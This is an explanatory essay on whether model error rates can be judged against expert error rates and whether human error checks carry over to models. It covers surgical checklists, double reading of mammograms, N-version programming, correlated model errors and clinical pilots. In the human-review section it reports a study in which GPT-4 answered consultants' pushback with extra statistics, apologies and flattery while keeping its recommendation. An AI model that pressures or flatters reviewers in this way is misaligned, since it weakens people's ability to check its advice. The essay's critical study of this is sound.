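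Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra is a specified change that a law firm can test on its own documents without knowing why the error rate fell. Part of the cost of switching is also known, since Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra costs about 60 percent more per task at the highest effort. But someone who wants to forecast the next model's error rate, or to improve a different company's model, needs to know what caused the fall. If most of it came from abstaining more, it can't continue for long, because a model that already declines nearly every question it would get wrong can't reduce its errors much further that way.

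### What an expert's error rate can prove

A low expert error rate shows that the task can be done with that few errors, a use of the comparison that the optimistic argument overlooks. If doctors make errors in only 1 percent of the notes they write from recordings, poor recordings or erratic marking cannot explain a model's 10 percent error rate.

When experts outperform a model, that proves its errors can be reduced, but only if both had the same information. In the Veterans Health Administration study, the clinicians worked from the same noisy recording as the AI scribes, so their higher scores show that the recording contained enough information for a much better note. In Asgari and colleagues' study, the clinicians likewise worked from the same transcripts as GPT-4 and left out less, so gaps in the transcripts can't explain all of the model's omissions.

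The proof fails for discharge summaries written by doctors who had met the patient. If 5 percent of summaries need a fact that only the doctor at the bedside knows, a model that reads only the notes will omit or guess that fact in 5 percent of its summaries, however good it is. If the doctor errs on 2 percent, that rate shows only what someone at the bedside can achieve. Recording the fact in the notes could reduce the model's errors in a way that no amount of training could.

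A low expert error rate also doesn't prove that a language model can match it. A low error rate from another language model is better evidence. On biographies without browsing, GPT-5-thinking had an error rate of 3.7 percent, compared with 24.2 percent for o3. This proves that o3's rate was not a limit on language models in general, which the same score from a human biographer could not have proved.

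A high expert error rate is even weaker evidence, because a model can do better than people, as GPT-OSS-120B did at high effort on the ARC grid puzzles.

Disagreements between experts can also help, by showing the minimum error rate the experts must have on average. Suppose two experts answer the same questions separately and disagree on 10 percent of them. If every question has one right answer, at least one expert is wrong on each of those, so their error rates average at least 5 percent. If one of them, picked at random, had written the answer key, we should expect at least 5 percent of the key to be wrong, and a perfect model would be marked wrong on those questions.

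Grading errors matter more when the measured error rate is low. Fan and colleagues note that about 3 percent of SimpleQA's answer key is probably wrong, and that GPT-5-thinking with web search gets 95.1 percent right. Faults in the key could therefore account for most of the remaining 4.9 percent. In HalluHard itself, two people checked whether sources supported about 120 claims and disagreed on 7.5 percent of them, which implies an average error of at least 3.75 percent. Errors of that size can't account for a hallucination rate of 30 percent.

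Developers sometimes attribute low scores to faulty marking without a human baseline. OpenAI believes that its medical benchmark HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", the highest score that inconsistent marking allows, although GPT-6 Astra scores only 58.3 out of 100. OpenAI may be right, but testing this would require doctors to answer the same questions under the same marking scheme. If they scored 80, the ceiling would be higher than OpenAI thinks.

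Disagreement is harder to interpret when the experts had different information, because each may have judged correctly from the information they had. In Yan and colleagues' study, doctors who worked without a model's help chose the same treatment as the hospital's specialist team in 73.1 percent of cases. The other 27 percent could be the doctors' errors, the team's errors, or cases where the team knew something the doctors didn't.

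The study's other group of doctors had the same kind of case materials plus a model's recommendation, and they matched the team in 88.6 percent of cases. The model presumably had no information about the patients beyond their files, so the files must have contained enough to reach the team's decision in nearly nine cases out of ten, unless the model and the team shared the same mistakes. Missing information and bad decisions by the team can then explain only about 11 of the 27 points. The other 16 or so were errors that the doctors without the recommendation could have avoided with the files they had.

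## Whether remedies for expert error work on models

Workplaces where errors have serious consequences have found ways to reduce them. Surgical teams go through checklists, a second radiologist reads the same scan, pharmacists learn from past mix-ups, and senior staff check their junior colleagues' work. The optimistic argument depends on the assumption that remedies which reduce expert error will also reduce a model's errors. But each remedy relies on some trait of the people involved that a model may not share.

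### Checklists

A checklist helps people who know what to do but might forget to do it. In *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a 19-item World Health Organization checklist at eight hospitals, in cities including Toronto, London, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. According to a summary of the paper on AHRQ PSNet, an American government site on patient safety, the team stops to go through the list before the anaesthetic, just before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room.

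*Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* reports that complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent of patients and deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent. The researchers compared each hospital with its own earlier results, so other changes during the year may explain part of the improvement.

David Urbach and colleagues later studied the checklist in Ontario, where the government had told hospitals to report publicly on their use of it. Their 2014 study covered 109,341 patients before the change and 106,360 after it, the most of any of the 13 studies in the review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Complications fell from 3.86 to 3.82 percent and deaths from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, but neither drop was statistically significant. A study that large would have clearly shown a fall in complications of more than a third,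 like the one in the first study.

Ontario's surgical teams may have forgotten fewer steps to begin with, or some may have ticked the boxes without checking. Other results are mixed as well. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which wound infections overall hardly changed, but infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 percent. That study looked at seven kinds of surgery, so even if the checklist did nothing, there would be about a 30 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁷) that at least one would show a significant change.

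According to *Safety of surgery*, pooled analyses consistently link the surgical checklist to fewer complications and deaths, but most of the underlying studies were observational and confidence in the results is critically low. The checklist probably helps some teams, but introducing it doesn't guarantee that a hospital will make fewer errors.

The nearest equivalent for a model is to have it or another program check the draft. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a 10-week pilot at a Stanford hospital. The system drafted a summary of each patient's stay, refined it, checked it for hallucinations, and linked every statement to the note it came from. Doctors gave detailed safety feedback on 100 drafts and reported missing information in 25 percent, factual mistakes in 20 percent, and made-up content in 2 percent.

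We would expect this pattern if the check worked, because comparing each statement with the notes can expose inventions but not omissions. But the pilot had no version without the check, so we can't tell whether the check caused the pattern.

A checklist wouldn't have prevented many of the omissions. Some concerned events that happened after the system wrote its draft overnight, and others concerned laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes. A doctor reminded to check pathology can open the report, but the model had no access to it, so asking it about pathology would only have made it more likely to guess.

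An extra step can also make the result worse, as it did when Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 list the facts of a consultation before writing the note.

### A second reader

In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a third radiologist or a discussion settles any disagreement. In a 2008 review of the evidence, Paul Taylor and Henry Potts concluded that this method finds more cancers than a single radiologist does and calls back fewer women for further tests.

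How much a second reader helps depends on whether the two readers miss the same cancers. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be their error rates and *r* the correlation between their errors. If *r* is 0, an error by one reader makes an error by the other no more likely. If *r* is 1, they always err together. The chance that both are wrong on a case is

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1−*p*₁)*p*₂(1−*p*₂)).

The first term is the joint error rate for independent readers. The second is the covariance of their errors, which is the amount by which the actual joint error rate exceeds the first term.

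If each reader errs on 10 percent of cases independently, both are wrong on 1 percent. If *r* is 0.5, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 percent. The second reader then repeats 55 percent of the first one's errors instead of 10 percent. (When the error rates are equal, *r* is the same number as κ, the measure of error consistency between test-takers.)

A less accurate reader can therefore be a better check. If the second reader erred on 30 percent of cases, but independently of the first, both would be wrong on 3 percent of cases instead of 5.5 percent. However, they would disagree on 34 percent of cases instead of 9 percent, and somebody would have to settle every disagreement.

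### Programs that failed together

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence decades before large language models existed. In N-version programming, several people separately write programs for the same task, and the computer takes a majority vote on their outputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and explains that cost was a major obstacle, since N programs cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, so people are experimenting with the method again.

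For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not to discuss the project with one another, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million test cases.

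Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 126.

One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 cases, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, also failed on all of them. In another pair, one program failed on 2,297 cases and the other on 936. If their failures had been independent, they would have coincided about twice. They coincided 325 times, although the correlation *r* between them was only about 0.22. When errors are rare, the joint error rate expected under independence, *p*₁*p*₂, is tiny, so even a modest correlation accounts for nearly all the joint errors.

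The programs shared faults because the students misunderstood the same things. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong result when the computer rounds numbers. Others remembered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. The student with the most experience of this kind of software also wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

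Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the researchers complained that some critics had misdescribed it. They accepted that voting might still improve reliability, but by less than it would if the versions failed independently. They warned that the result might not extend to other programs.

### Language models as second readers

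Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models answering questions with three wrong options, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among another 349 models, on questions that mostly had nine wrong options, the rates were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

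These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they aren't values of *r*. They matter to someone who uses one model to check another. Suppose two models each err on 10 percent of questions and *r* is 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5 percent of the questions. If they give the same answer in 60 percent of those cases, they agree on a false answer to 3.3 percent of all questions. On the other 2.2 percent, their disagreement would at least alert the user.

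Some of the agreement may come from faulty answer keys, which mark good models wrong when they share the right answer. Faulty questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's recorded errors, which might help explain why better models agree more. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, and that on one question all 37 chose the same wrong option. Either that option was extremely tempting or the key was wrong.

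*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested majority voting among 15 models. The majority answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. If 15 models were each right on 75 percent of questions and erred independently, their majority would be right on about 98 percent. When several of the 15 tested models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

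At least one of the models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, which the paper takes to mean that the group "knows" the answer. But 15 random guesses on a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7 percent of the time.

Using a model as a grader has a related problem. Kim and colleagues found that when a model grades others against its own answers, it overstates the accuracy of weaker models because it accepts wrong answers that match its own.

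None of these studies measured how often experts share wrong answers, so they don't show that models are worse second readers than people. But on LeGris and colleagues' grid puzzles, models' success rates correlated more closely with other models' than with people's. This suggests that a person may be a more independent check on a model than a second model.

Users also have to be willing to ask more than once. In the mailing-list exchange *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), one participant proposed putting each question to at least three AIs. Derek Jones replied that people who use models to save time are less likely to compare several answers.

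### Learning from mistakes

An expert who finds out about a mistake can change a habit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. GPT-4o checked the clinician's record during each visit and showed a red alert if it found a serious problem. The share of visits with at least one red alert on the first check fell from 45 percent at the start of the study to 35 percent at the end, so the clinicians were avoiding some problems before any alert appeared. The tool also checked the records of colleagues who couldn't see the alerts, and their figure stayed at 45 to 50 percent. The clinicians who saw the alerts had clearly learned something, though some of it may have been how to write records that GPT-4o wouldn't flag.

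A language model doesn't usually learn from its users in this way. What it learned in training stays fixed until the developer trains it further or replaces it. A user's correction can affect the rest of the conversation, and some products save notes for that user's later conversations, but other users will still get the original error.

Correcting the error for everyone requires the developer to change the model or the service's operator to change its instructions. In early testing at Penda, the tool raised too many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories, so the team relaxed the threshold. An edit to the tool's instructions applies to every clinic at once. Changing the clinicians' behaviour took individual scores and weekly coaching from colleagues, and those who left the most red alerts unresolved slipped back towards the end.

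New faults spread just as quickly. In OpenAI figures reported by Aigazine, GPT-5.1 Thinking made major errors in a larger share of its answers than GPT-5 Thinking did, so users who switched would on average have seen more of them. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a study of an AI scribe in California, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) advise hospitals to keep monitoring such tools because a change in the underlying algorithm could make the notes worse.

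If a hundred doctors rely on a model that is wrong about a dose, all their patients are at risk, and colleagues are less likely to notice the error than if only one doctor were wrong. However, complaints from a hundred practices are easier to notice than complaints from one, and a single correction to the model then fixes the problem in all of them.

### Review by a person

Organisations that use models usually rely on a person to catch errors. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* describes a test in which ten scientists and engineers read a model's answers to questions about their own papers, which made them close to ideal reviewers. All ten noticed, without prompting, that the model had misinterpreted something, but only one noticed an invented citation detail, because the model had got that scientist's own name wrong.

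The researchers then gave the ten reviewers a list of questions about specific kinds of error. According to the paper's table, eight of them found invented citation details at this stage, though the text names only five. This was their second look at the answers, which may have helped even without the list. The model was also small and is now old, so its errors may differ from those of current systems. Still, the result suggests that checklists can help reviewers who use them find model errors.

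Reviewers can also question the model about its answer. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried to check GPT-4's advice on which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When the consultants pushed back, GPT-4 added statistics that supported its original recommendation. If they persisted, its replies included apologies and flattery, but the recommendation did not change. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, so the 72 were probably the ones who challenged the model.

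Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the investment question may not have a correct answer. The second objection is stronger, since defending a reasonable recommendation isn't an error. A model that changed its answer whenever it was challenged would also abandon correct answers. Walsh doesn't report how often the consultants accepted a false claim, so we can't estimate from the study how many errors such reviewers miss.

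The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat, which is sensible whoever is right about the clothing brands. They also recommend having separate models criticise the output, but those models may make the same errors as the first.

Reviewers don't always edit drafts, either. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, 31 physicians used the scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. They rated 356 drafts and found that 5.3 percent contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. The vendor's records for 960 notes show that the physicians left 14.9 percent unedited.

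If serious errors were as common in the unedited notes as in the rest, about 60 of the 7,545 notes (0.8 percent) would have kept a serious error because nobody edited them. The real number may be lower, because doctors presumably left the best drafts alone. But a doctor who changes a few words may still miss the serious error.

Checking also takes time. Axios notes that it can use up the hours the tool saved, and cites a March 2026 paper in which service workers skipped checking mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. In the Stanford pilot, doctors used the model's text in 57 percent of 384 discharges, and the time they saved was not statistically significant. The pilot's 2 percent figure for made-up content includes only what the doctors noticed.

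### When the model reviews the person

At Penda, the clinicians treated patients and the model checked their work for errors. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the model's alerts. The study compared 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians who had access with 18,990 visits to 49 who didn't. (The paper's summary gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579.) A panel of 108 doctors, who knew nothing about the tool, then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

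| Kind of error | Relative reduction with the tool | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

Avoiding one diagnostic error in every 18 visits lowers the error rate by about 5.5 percentage points. Since that was a 16 percent relative reduction, the rate must have fallen from about 35 to 29 percent. By the same calculation, the treatment error rate fell from about 57 to 49 percent.

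These rates are high partly because the raters could count omissions, such as missing advice to the patient, as treatment errors. The raters also agreed with each other only moderately better than chance. The difference between the groups is more trustworthy than the rates, because the raters judged both groups without knowing which was which.

The raters saw only the written record, so some of the improvement may be in what clinicians wrote rather than what they did. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. That difference was not statistically significant, and about 60 percent of patients gave no answer. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and helped write it.

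Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the visits. Its ratings showed a 21.5 percent reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7 percent in the doctors' ratings. GPT-4.1 could rate many more records, so its estimate is more precise, but its ratings may also favor the treatments GPT-4o tends to recommend. Clinicians who followed GPT-4o's advice would then get better ratings even when the advice was wrong.

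The tool did much less in its first month. Treatment errors fell by only 4.3 percent, which could be chance, and clinicians often left the problems behind red alerts unresolved. Penda then made the tool faster and coached its staff, and the share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 percent, compared with 40 percent among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. As with the surgical checklist in Ontario, introducing the check was not enough if people didn't act on it.

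GPT-4o missed a good deal too. When its final check was green, meaning it had no concerns, the doctors still found a diagnostic error in 20.5 percent of visits, compared with 46.2 percent when it was red. The model could still help because it caught some errors that the clinicians had missed. This is good evidence that a model can reduce people's errors, but it doesn't show that anyone reduced the model's own errors.

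### Comparing error rates after checks

Professions organise their work around the errors people are known to make. Pharmacists query odd doses because doctors sometimes misplace a decimal point, and hospitals limit working hours because tired people make slips. An expert's error rate at work therefore depends partly on the institution. Before Penda used a language model, it built reminders for some common conditions into its record software. Within a year, adherence to the guidelines rose from the national level of 40 percent to over 90 percent, though Penda was also making other improvements.

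Many of these checks would work less well on a model. A law firm partner may know that a junior who writes a sloppy paragraph has probably been sloppy with the citations too, but a model can write an excellent paragraph that relies on a case that doesn't exist.

Even if a model makes fewer errors than the juniors, more of its errors could therefore reach the court, as in the earlier example of doctors and their colleagues. If 6 percent of the model's briefs contain a bad citation and partners catch only a third of those briefs, 4 percent of its briefs reach the court with a bad citation.

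An optimist can reply that the firm should build checks for the model's errors. A program that looks up every citation in a legal database might catch 90 percent of the model's bad ones, which would leave a bad citation in 0.6 percent of briefs even if no partner read them. (These numbers are made up.) The lookup is likely to be a more independent check than a second model, because a nonexistent case won't be in the database, however plausible it sounds.

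This is a good reply, and computers have some advantages here. A program can check every document without getting tired, and a hospital can run a new check silently before anyone relies on it, as Penda did. But the lookup would catch some of the juniors' errors too, so a fair comparison would give the juniors and the model the best checks the firm can afford. The lookup also wouldn't flag a real case that doesn't support the argument, or a relevant case that the brief leaves out.

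Checks for human error also developed over decades in which people kept making much the same slips, whereas developers replace models every few months. If a hospital switches from GPT-4o to a newer model, some of the old errors will disappear and new ones may appear, so the hospital will have to measure again how many errors its reviewers catch.
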